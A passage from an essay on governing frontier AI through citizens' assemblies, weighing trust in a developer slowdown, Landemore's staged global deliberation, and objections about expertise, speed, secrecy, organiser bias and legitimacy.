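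Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a shared slowdown is worth 3 to each of six developers, racing is worth 1, and slowing down alone is worth nothing. If *q* is the probability that any one rival will keep to the slowdown, and the rivals act independently, a developer does better by slowing down only if

3*q*⁵ > 1

which means that *q* must be greater than about 0.80. A developer that trusted each rival 80 per cent would just barely prefer to race. At 90 per cent, slowing down would be worth about 1.8 and it would prefer that by a wide margin. So fairly small gains in trust can matter a great deal.

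Landemore and Tang argue that trust requires verification and a witness that all sides believe. External evaluators working within the companies could provide some verification. But they are unlikely to reassure a rival government if the companies bring them in and write the thresholds they apply. A global assembly could remove part of that problem by giving evaluators a limit that no company or country had written for itself. But the assembly could not check the evaluators' measurements, so a government that thought they were lying would have no more reason to believe them.

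The comparison with hunting may also be too hopeful. A hare is worth the same whatever the other hunters do, but a lead in AI might be worth more if everyone else has stopped. If racing alone were worth 4 in the example above, a developer certain that its rivals would slow down would still prefer to race. Trust would not help then, and somebody would have to enforce the slowdown. Landemore and Tang think a shared slowdown is worth more than a temporary lead that might ruin everyone. They may be right about the world as a whole, but the decision to race depends on whether the leaders of each company and country believe it.

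Landemore's August essay describes how global deliberation could develop in stages. AI models would first question hundreds of millions of people and draft a statement of what they want from the technology. People would then discuss the draft with each other online. Local and national assemblies would follow, and a final global assembly could approve, change or replace the earlier text. She compares the force of the result to that of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce, though governments face some consequences for ignoring it.

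No world legislature exists to give such an assembly a mandate in the ordinary way. Governments could bind themselves by treaty to follow the assembly's limits. Without a treaty, its conclusions would be advice, though perhaps unusually hard to dismiss.

### Competence, speed and secrecy

The most obvious objection to all these procedures is that ordinary people know too little. Cambridge, Massachusetts, faced this worry in 1976, when Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for combining the DNA of different species. The city appointed a board of residents, including a nurse, a nun and an engineer. Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026) recounts that, after months of hearings, the board recommended allowing the research with safeguards much like the ones scientists had proposed the year before. The city council then made safeguards law.

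The city ended up agreeing with the scientists, but its months of hearings gave residents the chance to disagree. Their approval therefore gave neighbours a reason to accept the laboratory that the scientists' own recommendation could not. Observer also credits the city's clear rules with attracting its biotechnology industry, though having Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology nearby presumably helped more.

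The objection that an assembly lacks expertise also applies to elected politicians. Prospect's *Politicians have got no hope when it comes to AI* (2026) describes a US senator asking Mark Zuckerberg how Facebook could make money if it was free. An assembly that spends three months on one subject could easily know more about it than most legislators.

Speed is a more serious problem. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks after saying that it might be at the Critical level. No assembly could recruit members, brief them and reach a conclusion in that time. Some people consider even legislatures too slow. Obsolete quotes Amodei as saying in February that he would not yet give representative governments input into Claude's constitution, because "the legislative process is so slow".

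An assembly can avoid this problem by deciding before the emergency. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that citizens set limits on what officials may do and later review whether officials kept to them. For example, California's advisers want officials to have compelling evidence before they shut down a model, and an assembly could help define how strong that evidence should be. DemocracyNext's *AI governance* adds that deliberation may usefully slow things down. This helps with decisions that can wait, but not when a model is already causing harm.

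Deciding early is also risky. *World citizen assembly about AI announcement* describes a hypothetical world assembly on climate in the early 1970s that treated climate change as a problem for the distant future. Politicians could have cited its conclusion for decades. An expiry date on such conclusions, like the two-year limit in Frazier's plan, would make this less likely.

Secrecy restricts what an assembly can review. Members can set a general limit without knowing how a model helps with a weapon, but when they review a particular decision from a summary, it might leave out the fact that would have changed their minds. A few members could get security clearance and report to the rest, as members of some parliamentary intelligence committees do. The others would have to trust them, but those few would have no stake in the model.

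### Organisers and ignored advice

Whoever runs an assembly can influence its conclusions by choosing the question, the speakers and the reading material. The Swiss assembly met at an AI research centre, and its proposals included long-term funding for research. The members may well have wanted this anyway, and a separate association designed the process, but a critic of AI research would have reason to be suspicious. Frazier's council has a similar problem because experts from government and industry would prepare its training material.

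Using AI to run a consultation can influence the result in a less visible way. Landemore cites an investigation by The Economist, which compared the values expressed in the answers of 25 frontier models with those in a survey covering 88 countries. The models' answers were often more extreme than the average respondent's, and some models' answers were more secular or individualist than those of any society. If such models summarised what millions of people said, the summary might shift towards the values in the models' own answers. This is one reason Landemore wants people to discuss and correct the first draft. Letting critics choose some of the speakers and publishing all the briefing material would help in any assembly.

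Even an excellent assembly is of little use if nobody has to listen to it. Before France's climate convention first met in 2019, President Macron promised to pass on its proposals "without filter". After it reported in 2020, he rejected some of them and parliament weakened others. A government could instead promise to hold a referendum on an assembly's recommendations, or accept a legal duty to adopt each one or explain in writing why not. A developer could sign a contract with similar terms, but might later refuse to renew it.

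If an assembly's decisions were binding, as some people would prefer, its members would face a version of the question Estlund put to Caplan. They might be better informed than other citizens after three months of study, but nobody elected them. A defender could reply that everyone had the same chance of selection, as with a jury. That makes the selection fair, provided people can afford to take part, but it doesn't explain why everyone else must obey the people selected. A jury can send someone to prison because the law gives it that power. An assembly would also need a law authorizing it to set a binding deployment threshold, and the public would need a way to change that law if the assembly chose badly.
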